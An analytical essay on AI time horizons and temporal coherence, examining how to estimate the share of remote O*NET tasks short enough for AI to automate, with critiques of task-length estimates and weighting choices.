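# How long AI can stay on task, and how much remote work that lets it automate

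## What the calculation claims and what it needs

Temporal coherence is an AI system's ability to pursue one goal through a long run of dependent steps without losing quality. A system that lacks it can be quick and skilful and still fail to finish a job that takes a person a week. Researchers can therefore estimate how much work AI could take over by finding out how long each job takes a person and the longest job AI can finish, then counting the jobs shorter than that.

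Teaching economics is a good example of work that needs coherence. O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The O*NET OnLine entry for economists lists sixteen tasks, including "Teach theories, principles, and methods of economics". That one task can cover a whole semester, with a syllabus, a few dozen lectures, problem sets, office hours, a midterm and a final exam. A language model can write a decent lecture on monopoly and mark a problem set, but the steps depend on one another. Students need to have understood marginal cost in week four to follow the lecture on monopoly in week nine. If the midterm shows that half of them didn't, the instructor has to notice, go back over it, drop a topic from the end of the course, and remember to leave that topic out of the final exam. An AI system could do each piece well on request and still teach a bad course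 if it didn't make these adjustments.

Small risks compound over a long task. Suppose the course runs for fifteen weeks, the AI gets each week right 95% of the time, and it can't repair a bad week. The probability that it gets the whole course right is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. This figure is only an illustration, because real mistakes are rarely all fatal and repairing them is a large part of what a coherent worker does.

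Nobody has a direct measure of coherence, and step counts are a poor substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long runs by AI agents, describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions had any outside effect. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An agent that keeps failing and retrying can also turn a job of twenty operations into eighty, so a step count partly measures the agent's mistakes.

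The usual substitute is human working time. A task's effective task time is how long a competent person working alone needs to complete one instance of it, excluding waiting. If marking a pile of essays takes four hours of work, its effective task time is four hours, even if the essays arrive over a week. The matching measure for an AI system is its time horizon, the task length in human working time at which a curve fitted to the system's results predicts a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI runs for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement page of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

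The calculation is also limited to remote tasks, meaning tasks that a person can do entirely from a computer away from the workplace. This keeps the comparison fair to software.

### Rating AI by the length of a task

The idea of a horizon predates the calculation and was originally about training. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. One input was the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience a model must go through, in seconds of subjective time, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra's formula multiplies the computation per subjective second by the number of seconds in one horizon and the number of horizons the model has to see. Other things equal, a skill that shows its results after an hour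 takes 3,600 times as much computation to train as one that shows them after a second. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to several years plausible, and called horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in that part of the estimate.

Cotra also guessed that models trained only on short-horizon problems could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, probably whether measured by hours, wages or value added. Cotra's examples were customer service calls, scheduling, routine coding and similar work done in short, repetitive chunks. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, seemed to Cotra able to do tasks that take a person less than a minute.

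In the 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo calls a system a t-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts who are given time t, on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at trivia and recognising objects; a one-hour AGI at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs; and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a large piece of software. Ngo thought the systems of the day were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He expected AI to reach the shorter times first mainly because staying coherent gets harder as an episode runs longer and takes a language model further from the situations it saw in training.

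A reader objected in the comments that what a person does during the month matters a great deal. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of lidar (a laser range sensor) might both take a month, but the reader expected AI to manage the summary soon and the invention perhaps never without new algorithms. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but still expected it to master them closer together than one would otherwise think. The calculation depends a good deal on which of them is right.

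In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) turned this idea, which they credit to Ngo, into a measurement. Their standard is less demanding than Ngo's because an agent only has to complete the task, and the tasks come mostly from software and research. They estimated that the best system of early 2025 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every seven months.

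### The argument

With these terms in place, the inference is short.

1. The coherence a task needs grows roughly in proportion to its effective task time.
2. Every AI system has a limit to its coherence, and its time horizon measures that limit.
3. An AI system working unaided cannot do a task that needs more coherence than it has.

Without help, AI can therefore take over at most the coherence-limited share of remote tasks, meaning those whose effective task time is no longer than the AI's time horizon.

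It would sound odd to say that a human worker has such a limit. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that a poor programmer writes bad programs of any length and a good one can write both short and long ones. The group treats AI differently because people who get longer for a hard task usually do better, while the AI agents in METR's tests levelled off once a task lay beyond their horizon. It also recommends watching Anthropic's Claude play Pokémon. In 2025, Claude spent hours in levels that a person would clear in minutes, forgetting where it was and going round in loops.

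The conclusion only rules tasks out, because a task can be short enough and still be beyond AI for reasons unrelated to length. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made this point with email soon after the METR paper came out. The best systems had a horizon of about an hour, and most emails take less time than that to write, but people still wrote their own. One of the group's researchers looked through the past year's messages to find what would have stopped AI from writing each one. To answer a note about a job, the AI would have needed information about whether the researcher wanted the job and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a project, it would have needed the contents of a conversation that it had no record of. Developers can fix some of this by giving the AI access to a calendar, but the rest depends on how much of their working lives people are willing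 to record.

Reliability is another obstacle. A co-author of the horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), warns that an X-hour horizon does not mean AI can be given every task shorter than X hours, because some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation. A person may need to step in half as often, but the AI will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix.

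### When the share is really a ceiling

Missing context and poor reliability put actual automation below the ceiling, possibly far below, but the ceiling still holds. It would not hold if AI could do tasks above the task-length cutoff, which could happen in several ways.

Some tasks are long without needing much coherence. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. O*NET's compilers did not divide work into tasks with this distinction in mind. Teaching economics is a single task in the entry for economists, but O*NET OnLine's *Economics Teachers, Postsecondary* spreads the same work over many of its 22 tasks, including lectures, course materials, marking, class discussions and office hours. A semester of teaching is therefore one task of several months under the first job title and a handful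 of tasks lasting hours or days under the second, even though the work and the AI are the same. Some single tasks also take people an extremely long time and AI very little, as Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), so the time a task takes people cannot fully explain what AI can do.

Somebody might also split a long task into short ones. Ngo thinks that people can almost always break projects of more than a year into parts that do not require the full picture. If the same is true of week-long projects, a manager or another AI system could hand out the parts, and the horizon would no longer limit what could be automated. Epoch AI takes this idea to its extreme, where an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. The group calls that absurd because each fragment depends on context from the others and it becomes hard to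 tell which fragment caused a failure. This reply is convincing for one-second fragments but much weaker for half-day pieces, since many offices already divide their work into pieces of about that size. The argument therefore needs the word "unaided", because the ceiling applies to an AI system that receives the whole task, and a person who divides the task and checks the results can get the system to do work above that ceiling.

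AI's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so there is no sharp limit. METR reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A ceiling set at the 50% horizon is too low for an employer who can check results easily, and who may let the AI try a four-hour task five times and keep the one good answer. It is too high for an employer who needs the job done right the first time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so any ceiling has to be stated with its success rate.

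Finally, the horizon has to be measured on the same kind of work as the tasks it is applied to. METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method elsewhere, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on reading the screen. A system with a four-hour horizon in programming would therefore have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes in that kind of computer use. Using a horizon that is too long for the work makes the ceiling higher than it should be, but AI still can't exceed it. The horizon can also be too short. Tamay Besiroglu, cited by Epoch AI, calculated that the same analysis applied to chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. In office tasks that resemble chess in this respect, AI could far exceed a ceiling based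 on software tasks.

### The steps

*Sequential coherence: a bottleneck in automation* seems to have been the first study to apply the argument to O*NET. A team wrote it in 2025 at a hackathon with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and used "sequential coherence" to mean temporal coherence. They had a language model estimate how long each remote task takes a person, then compared the estimates with METR's trend. The model put about 80% of the tasks at eight hours or less, and the team projected that by 2030 lack of coherence would rule out automating almost none of them. They stated that this projection assumes AI lacks nothing else it needs for the tasks.

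Their calculation, with the choices that it involves spelled out, goes as follows. The numbers are invented, for five tasks of an economics teacher.

1. Take O*NET's tasks and keep the remote ones. Suppose these are recording grades, writing a homework assignment, preparing a lecture, revising a course, and researching and publishing a paper.
2. Choose the task weight, which is how much a task counts in the total. One can go by the number of tasks, by working time or by wages. Here each task counts for one fifth.
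3. Estimate the effective task time of each: 15 minutes, 2 hours, 5 hours, 40 hours and 400 hours.
4. Measure the AI's time horizon at a chosen success rate, say 4 hours at 50%.
5. Check, on the success curve (the AI's probability of success plotted against the time the task takes a person), that the AI really does fail more often as tasks get longer. If it does not, the horizon is no guide to which tasks are out of reach.
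6. Add up the weights of the tasks no longer than the horizon. Two of the five qualify, so the coherence-limited share is 40%. At an 80% success rate, with a horizon one fifth as long, only recording grades qualifies and the share is 20%.
7. Project the horizon forward using its doubling time, which is how long the best available horizon takes to double. At seven months, the 50% horizon passes the lecture in a little over two months, the course revision in just under two years and the research paper in just under four.
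8. Compare the projected share with the work AI has actually taken over, and only then try to put a value on it in money.

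## Choosing the remote tasks and how much each one counts

The first step in the calculation is to choose the remote tasks and decide how much each one counts. These choices can change the answer a lot. In the invented job below, the share that fits under an eight-hour limit is 75%, 99% or 33%, depending only on how one counts.

### What O*NET records

O*NET divides American work into roughly 900 occupations and gives each a list of task statements, most of them a sentence long. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 statements, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, and each belongs to exactly one occupation.

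The ratings for the task statements come from surveys. The U.S. Department of Labor's *O*Net Data Collection, Individuals and Households* (2023) includes the form for experts on nannies' work, which lists 19 tasks such as "Supervise and assist with homework". Respondents say whether each task is relevant to the job. If it is, they rate how often a nanny does it, on a seven-step scale from once a year or less to hourly or more often, and how important it is, on a five-step scale. The form has no question about how long a task takes, so anyone who wants task lengths has to estimate them.

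O*NET labels a task "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. The other rated tasks are "supplemental". O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations.

### Sorting remote tasks from the rest

O*NET has no rating for whether a task is remote, so researchers have to add that label. In 2025, Matthew Barnett did this for Epoch AI by having OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in the database. It labeled 34% of them remote. *Sequential coherence: a bottleneck in automation* uses the same labels. The 80% of tasks that it puts at eight hours or less are therefore 80% of the remote tasks, or about 27% of all tasks in O*NET.

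Barnett read a small random sample of the labels and thought they looked accurate, but that is weak evidence for more than 18,000 decisions. Barnett also compared the result with Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), and the two did not match well.

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman sorted whole occupations by whether they could be done remotely. Using O*NET's surveys of working conditions and activities, they ruled out an occupation if it met any of fifteen conditions, such as that most respondents work outdoors every day, that the average respondent uses email less than once a month, or that working directly with the public is very important. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages. When Barnett grouped the task labels by occupation, only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled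 remote, and only 18% had all of their top three.

Barnett suspects that the pandemic changed people's standards, since they accepted remote versions of work normally done in person, such as medical appointments by video. Dingel and Neiman also weight occupations by their number of jobs, while Barnett's 13% counts every occupation once. In addition, an occupation fails Barnett's test if even one of its top five tasks is in-person. If remote tasks were scattered at random across occupations, fewer than 1% of occupations would pass (0.34⁵ is about 0.5%), so the 13% result implies that remote tasks are heavily concentrated in certain occupations.

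A single judgement about teachers can change the estimate considerably. Dingel and Neiman's rule classifies 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed reasonable to them when so many schools were teaching remotely. If one decides instead that teachers need a classroom, the national share of jobs that can be done from home falls by about six percentage points.

For a calculation about AI, labelling individual tasks as remote is better than labelling whole occupations. A massage therapist has to be in the room with the client but can write up the treatment record anywhere, and a filter on occupations would exclude both tasks. It would also include the in-person tasks in mostly remote jobs.

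Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a mixture of the two approaches to choose jobs for *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional work. They had GPT-4o label each task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting. Registered nurses met this threshold, although Dingel and Neiman estimated that only 5% of jobs among healthcare practitioners, the group that includes nurses, could be done from home. The 60% rule makes sense for finding occupations with plenty of computer work to test, but it would be a poor way to measure how much remote work exists, because up to 40% of a qualifying job can be in person.

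Small changes to such a filter have large effects. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) starts from 18,796 tasks and keeps those that GPT-4o labels as possible to finish on a computer, in occupations that mainly involve computer use, if workers do them more than monthly. This leaves 2,131 tasks, or 11%. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) describes the same two computer criteria without the monthly cut-off and keeps 10,131 tasks, or 54%. It also reports that GPT-4o sometimes excluded nursing and education jobs, although the same model's labels had let registered nurses into GDPval. A frequency cut-off is particularly harmful here because rare tasks tend to be the long ones, so dropping them makes the work look shorter than it is. For example, a teacher may revise a course once a year but record grades every week.

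*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) provides the best evidence that language models can do this kind of sorting. Two models rated how much of each O*NET task an AI agent could take over. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed with the models' consensus at 0.85. These figures are about delegation, so they don't show that Barnett's remote labels are right, but they make it more plausible that a careful version of the exercise would work.

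Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also record separately the barriers an agent faces: the need for a body, a law or licence that requires a human, a need for in-person trust, or lack of access to systems and data. A remote filter should mostly exclude tasks that need a body. A radiologist can write a report from home even though a licensed human has to sign it. A labelling model shouldn't mark that report "not remote" because of the signature, since that would make the filter a forecast about regulation.

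### What a task counts for

Once the remote tasks are chosen, each needs a weight. Let *t* be a task's effective task time in hours, *n* the number of times a year a worker does it, and *w* its weight. With a limit of *H* hours, the share is

share = (sum of *w* over tasks with *t* ≤ *H*) ÷ (sum of *w* over all remote tasks)

Setting every *w* to 1 gives the share of tasks. Setting *w* = *n* × *t* gives the share of working time, and multiplying this *w* by the hourly wage gives the share of pay. Combining occupations also requires multiplying *w* by the number of people in each.

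A count of tasks can show how many kinds of work AI might be coherent enough to do. It is a bad measure of how much work that is, because an occupation with thirty task statements counts twice as much as one with fifteen, even if it employs a hundredth as many people. Hours are the right unit for estimating how much labour AI might replace, and wages for estimating how much of the payroll goes to that labour.

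Take an economics teacher with four remote tasks. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Hours each time | Times a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording grades | 0.25 | 200 | 50 |
| Writing a homework assignment | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Preparing a lecture | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Researching and publishing a paper | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Total | | 287 | 1,200 |

Three of the four tasks take less than eight hours, so with equal weights the share is 75%. Those three take up 400 of the 1,200 hours, so weighting by time makes it 33%. Weighting by frequency alone makes it 99%, because only two of the 287 pieces of work are papers.

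Weighting tasks by time doesn't always lower the share of work AI can automate. Someone may spend nearly all day answering customers' questions but also write three long reports each year. Counting each task equally would make the job look like mostly long tasks, even though the person spends nearly all their time on a short one.

Wages matter only when there is more than one occupation. Suppose the teacher earns $60 an hour, and add a payroll clerk who earns $20 an hour and also works 1,200 remote hours a year, all on tasks of less than eight hours. Together they spend 1,600 of their 2,400 remote hours, or 67%, on short tasks, but those tasks account for $48,000 of their $96,000 in pay for remote work, or 50%.

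### Weights from how often people do a task

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, derive task weights from the O*NET surveys alone. They convert each frequency answer into a number of times a year: 0 for never, 1 for yearly or less, rising through 4, 24 and 104 to 260 for daily, then 780, and 2,080 for hourly or more. They average these numbers over the respondents, so a task that half of them do daily and half never do gets 130. A task's weight is its average divided by the total for all tasks in the occupation.

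By this measure, the top three tasks make up about 31% of the work in an average occupation. Work is even more concentrated across the whole economy, where the top 1% of tasks account for 18% of labour and the top 10% for 61%. If these estimates are roughly right, counting every task equally gives most of the weight to tasks people seldom do.

Bouquet and Sheffi also show that the choice between hours and wages matters in real data. Tasks for which software built on language models could at least halve the time needed make up 42% of employment but about 52% of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of them. For the wage figure, they divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to the task shares. An hour of filing therefore costs as much as an hour of analysis if the same person does both, so the wage figure doesn't measure how much an employer values each part of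 a job.

The method treats every task in an occupation as equally long, which Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge may give too little weight to rare but long tasks. To test this, they made all non-routine tasks twice as long as routine ones, and the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the recalculated shares. When they made non-routine tasks five times as long, the original shares explained 56%. They consider it unlikely that task lengths differ by more than a factor of ten, whereas task frequencies differ by a factor of up to 2,080.

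This defence may be good enough for their purposes, but it fails here. The calculation in this section is meant to separate long tasks from short ones, so it makes little sense to assume that all tasks are equally long. In the example, publishing a paper takes 1,600 times as long as recording grades, and a real teacher's tasks could easily differ as much. Their test also lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same amount, so it can't show what happens when one task is far longer than the rest.

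### Weights from time

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimate the time spent on each task by multiplying its frequency by the time one instance takes. They first tried asking a language model for the times directly, but when combined with O*NET's frequencies, its answers implied more hours than people actually work.

They then asked for less. For each pair of tasks in an occupation, GPT-5.2 only had to say which takes longer to do once. The researchers discarded answers the model was unsure of and combined the rest into a ranking. Then they looked for task times that respect the ranking and fill a seven-hour working day:

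sum over all tasks of (times per day) × (hours each time) = 7

Usually more than one set of times fits these conditions, so they chose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest task. They also tried making the shares as even as possible, which changed the results little.

To check the rankings, they had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, compare tasks from their own jobs. The correlation between the workers' combined ranking and the estimated one ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That correlation is only moderate, but individual workers agreed with their colleagues' combined ranking about as well. Workers probably disagree partly because two people in the same occupation, such as two lawyers, can have quite different jobs.

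The new weights differ greatly from the usual substitutes. Whether a task is core or supplemental explains only 1.3% of the variation in time shares. Ranking tasks by frequency gave an order significantly correlated with their time shares in only 131 of 876 occupations. In those occupations the correlation was negative on average, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less of the working day. This is strong evidence against using frequency alone, although the time shares are estimates rather than timings of people at work.

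Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their weights to a well-known measure of exposure to AI, which is based on whether a language model could save much of the time a task takes. Of the 25 most exposed occupations, 11 dropped off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs. Actuaries, statisticians and economists were among those that replaced them. Actuaries rose from 37% exposed to 89%, because they spend most of their time on calculation and analysis and little on the negotiating and testifying that AI can't speed up. Economists rose from 44% to 88%, while massage therapists fell from 44% to 16%.

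Weighting tasks by time may well move an economist's exposed share and coherence-limited share in opposite directions. Analysis and writing take up a lot of time, and AI can help with them, so time weights raise the exposed share. But a single piece of research can take weeks, which is too long for an AI system with an eight-hour horizon, so the same weights would lower the coherence-limited share.

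These estimates are the best available weights, but they are less reliable as task lengths. A ranking can show that a paper takes longer than a lecture, but not whether it takes twice or eighty times as long. The size of that gap comes from the researchers' other assumptions. In 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution.

### How a bad choice shows itself

The easiest check is to add up the hours. Suppose that, according to a survey, economics teachers write a homework assignment and prepare a lecture every working day, and someone estimates that these take two and five hours. That comes to 1,820 hours of a 2,080-hour working year. The remaining 260 hours have to cover everything else and are not enough for even one paper, so either the frequencies or the lengths must be wrong. Counting every task equally can't be checked this way because it uses no hours,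 which is a reason to trust it less.

Strange results for familiar jobs are another warning. Massage therapists should not look highly exposed to language models, and a filter that excludes nurses under one wording but includes them under another needs checking before anyone uses its total. Running the calculation with two sets of weights also helps. If the answers are far apart, as they are for the teacher, the cause is probably a few long tasks, which someone should check individually.

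Missing ratings are easier to overlook. Patwardhan and colleagues found no task ratings for software developers in the two O*NET releases they used, so they weighted all tasks equally in such occupations. Dropping the unrated occupations would have excluded software developers, the occupation for which measurements of AI's time horizon are most relevant.

Sometimes the mistake appears only when a share of tasks is used as a share of something else. *Sequential coherence* applied its 80% to five groups of occupations to get a dollar value, and Barnett used the 34% as the remote share of work in a model of economic growth. Both steps would be correct if every task took the same amount of paid time, but the evidence on time shares contradicts that.

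Weighting tasks by time corrects for how many task statements a job has, but not for statements that cover too much or too little work. If O*NET listed the teacher's research (300 hours) and writing-up (100 hours) as two tasks, the equal-weight share would fall from 75% to 60%, although the teacher would be doing the same work. The time-weighted share would stay at 33%. But if O*NET described each paper as fifty steps of eight hours, every task would fit under the limit and even the time-weighted share would rise to 100%.

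## Estimating how long each task takes a person

*Sequential coherence*, a hackathon paper, uses a language model's estimates to conclude that about 80% of remote tasks take a person eight hours or less. That figure seems to be based on the shortest times the model gave as plausible, and the paper does not check it against timed work.

### The hackathon team's method

The team gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, each task along with details of the occupation. If the description was clear enough, the model estimated how long a person would need, excluding waiting time. In consistency tests, its answers to vague task statements alternated among a few values, so the team used a lower and an upper bound for each task.

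To keep the answers realistic, team members estimated how long about a hundred tasks take themselves, using data where they could find it. They then changed the model and the prompt until the model's estimates were close enough to their own.

The team estimated that 80% of tasks took eight hours or less, half took between two and twenty hours, few took more than a week, and only a handful took more than six months. About 80% of tasks also fitted into a working day in each of the five occupation groups with the most remote work, except architecture and engineering.

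For 90% of tasks, the upper bound was at most ten times the lower one, which is still a wide range. If a task takes between two and twenty hours, for example, an AI system with an eight-hour horizon would be coherent enough for only part of that range.

### Which bound the 80% uses

The 80% almost certainly comes from the lower bounds, though the team doesn't say which bound it used. Three quarters of the tasks have a lower bound of one day or less, and three quarters have an upper bound of six days or less. If a day means eight working hours, roughly 75% of tasks fit within eight hours based on the model's lower bounds. Using the middle of each range could only reduce that share. The difference between 75% and 80% may be rounding.

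With upper bounds, the share must be below 75%, and may be far below, since only three quarters of tasks fit within even six days. When the team says that half of tasks take two to twenty hours, it may mean that the median lower bound is two hours and the median upper bound is twenty. In that case, fewer than half of the tasks would fit within eight hours at their upper bounds. A typical middle estimate would be √(2 × 20), or about 6.3 hours, so slightly more than half would fit within eight hours at their middle estimates. The same set of estimates could then support a share of 80%, slightly more than half, or less than half, depending on which estimate is used for each task.

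There is a reasonable case for using the lower bounds. The coherence argument only rules tasks out, and it can't rule out a whole task if the shortest version fits within the horizon. But the team also concluded that coherence would not be a bottleneck for very long, and that claim depends on the longer versions too, because somebody still has to do them.

### What the hundred hand estimates can show

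The model's match with the hand estimates is weak evidence of its accuracy on other tasks, because the team kept adjusting the prompt until the two sets of estimates matched. The same prompt could have produced poor estimates for the other six thousand or so remote tasks. The usual safeguard is to tune the prompt on some of the hand-estimated tasks, say sixty, and test it once on the other forty.

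Even that test would only show whether the model's estimates match those of the team, whose members probably haven't done most of these jobs. The team acknowledges that people struggle to estimate how long things take, and hopes to replace its estimates with experimental data.

A hundred tasks is also a small sample. Even if the team had picked them at random and known their exact lengths, an 80% share would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The problem is worse for long tasks. If 5% of tasks take more than a week, a sample of a hundred will contain about five of them, which isn't enough to tell whether the model usually gets long tasks wrong.

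### Working hours and calendar hours

One of the team's examples mixes working hours with calendar hours. The estimate for the O*NET task "Conduct research in a particular field of knowledge and publish findings" ranges from 40 hours to one year, which the team describes as a 216-fold difference. 216 times 40 hours is 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours each. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, so the difference in working time is fifty-fold.

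The table shows other estimates converted in the same way. The last column assumes, as the team did, that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months.

| Estimate | Calendar hours | Working hours | Overstated by | Delay in the projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 | 8 | 3 times | 11 months |
| 1 week | 168 | 40 | 4.2 times | 14 months |
| 1 month | 720 | 167 | 4.3 times | 15 months |
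| 1 year | 8,640 | 2,000 | 4.3 times | 15 months |

Elsewhere the team treats a day as eight hours of work, so the mistake may affect only the longest estimates. If so, the 80% would not change, but the longest tasks would look more than four times as long as they are. The mistake partly offsets the use of lower bounds, which makes tasks look shorter than they are.

Weighting tasks by time makes the mistake more serious. In the previous section's example, short tasks take up a third of the economics teacher's time, and each of the two papers takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Counting every hour in those ten weeks would give 1,680 hours per paper and reduce the share of time spent on short tasks to 11%. The teacher's hours would also add up to 3,760 a year, which is high enough to suggest an error.

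### One instance or a standing duty

The research task has such a wide range partly because O*NET doesn't specify how much research the task covers. It could be a single piece of research, such as writing one paper, or an ongoing duty that lasts as long as the teacher's job. An ongoing duty can be measured in hours per week or year, but it has no length to compare with a time horizon.

The O*NET task "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class" could mean a single meeting or a semester-long duty. A meeting with one student about an essay might take 30 minutes. If the teacher holds two office hours a week for fifteen weeks, the duty takes 30 hours a semester. An AI system with an eight-hour horizon would be coherent enough for the meeting but not for the semester-long duty.

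A single meeting is usually the better unit for office hours, because the teacher can help one student without remembering what the others asked. A single lecture is too small a unit for teaching the course, because each lecture has to fit with the ones before it. One way to decide is to imagine a substitute taking over. The meetings are separate instances if the substitute needs only a short note to see the next student. The whole course is one instance if a substitute starting in week nine would have to find out what the class did and misunderstood in the first eight weeks.

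A model given only the task statement has to pick one of these readings itself, and may pick differently for similar tasks. The hackathon team doesn't address this in its description of its method. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used one prompt to estimate the length of a single instance, meaning the hours a competent professional would need to do the work in a particular conversation with Claude. They used a separate prompt to estimate how many hours a week workers in an occupation typically spend on each of their tasks.

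People need the same guidance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained workers to recognise a single instance of a task before asking them which of two tasks takes longer.

### What workers report

Another option is to write out specific instances of a task and ask people who do the job how long each one takes. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech research group did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They mainly wanted to know whether workers would accept AI's answers, but they also asked how long the work would take a person.

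The researchers had GPT-5 turn O*NET's task statements into assignments of up to about 150 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged whether each assignment was realistic and representative, and the researchers replaced those that weren't. One assignment asks a waiter to write three separate bills for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. A worker estimated that this would take five minutes. Another worker estimated four hours for a status presentation on a delayed software project.

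The results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 O*NET tasks. Most took between one and ten hours, with a median of 2.75 hours. About a tenth took half an hour or less, and about a tenth took 25 hours or more. The average was much higher than the median, at 10.6 hours, because a few assignments were very long.

If task times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, then a median of 2.75 hours and a 90th percentile of 25 hours imply that about 73% of tasks take eight hours or less. This is fairly close to the hackathon team's 80%, although the method is very different. Architecture and engineering tasks were also unusually long in the survey, averaging 21.3 hours, the most of any job family, compared with 3.2 hours in office and administrative support.

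The agreement is some evidence that the typical remote task takes hours rather than weeks, but the two samples differ. Mertens and colleagues started with tasks where, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model would cut the time needed by more than 10%. These make up 63% of O*NET tasks, almost twice the share that are remote by Barnett's labels, and include parts of in-person jobs such as waiting tables.

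The survey is much less informative about long tasks. The researchers designed each assignment to contain all the information a worker would need and to have a good answer that fits on three pages. This excludes much of what makes a job take months, such as finding information, waiting for reactions and changing the plan. For the task "Devise programs to develop executive potential among employees in lower-level positions", the assignment was to design a nine-month training program for 20 to 30 people, which a worker estimated would take one week. That may be right for the design, but the assignment doesn't include running the program, which is when the designer would find out which parts don't work. If one instance of the task is the whole program from start to finish, it takes far longer than a week.

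The times are also individual workers' estimates rather than measurements. Nearly all respondents gave their estimates after reading five AI answers of at most about 700 words each, which may have made the work seem smaller. The researchers removed people who gave implausible times, which filters out careless answers but could also exclude a few people whose work really does take that long.

### What conversations with AI suggest

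Tamkin and McCrory's estimates are much shorter. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long a professional with the necessary skills, background information and tools would have needed to do the same work without AI. The average was 1.4 hours. For each O*NET task, they used the median estimate from the conversations about it.

The table compares average hours per task in four fields.

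| Field | Workers' reports for written assignments | Claude's estimates for conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Arts, design and media | 14.1 | 1.6 |
| Legal | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| Education | 7.5 | 1.7 |

Some of the gap comes from using medians, which reduces the influence of rare long conversations. The main reason is probably that people bring a chatbot only part of a task. A manager may ask Claude for help with a budget table and then spend two days on the rest of the budget. Anthropic also notes that people probably choose work they think Claude will be good at.

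The conversation times are therefore a poor substitute for task lengths in a calculation about coherence. If AI can only handle short pieces of work, people will mostly bring it short pieces. Anyone who treated those pieces as typical of all work would conclude that most work is short enough for AI.

Tamkin and McCrory tested whether a language model can estimate how long tasks take. They first changed the wording of the prompt, for example from "employee with appropriate skills" to "skilled professional". The estimates stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions on a logarithmic scale. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects whose developers had recorded how long the work took. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own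 estimates.

Claude did quite well given that it saw only a short description, while the developers knew the code. But the gap between 0.9 and 0.46 shows that a model can give consistent answers without being accurate, so the hackathon team's consistency test is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate. Showing Claude ten tasks with their real times hardly helped. The correlation rose to 0.48, but a measure of how well Claude ranked the tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

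Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If a model's estimate were always √(2 × *t*), where *t* is the true time in hours, it would put a 15-minute task at 42 minutes, a 32-hour task at eight hours and a 400-hour task at 28 hours. With an eight-hour limit, the calculation would wrongly include every task that takes between 8 and 32 hours. With a one-hour limit, it would wrongly exclude every task that takes between 30 minutes and an hour.

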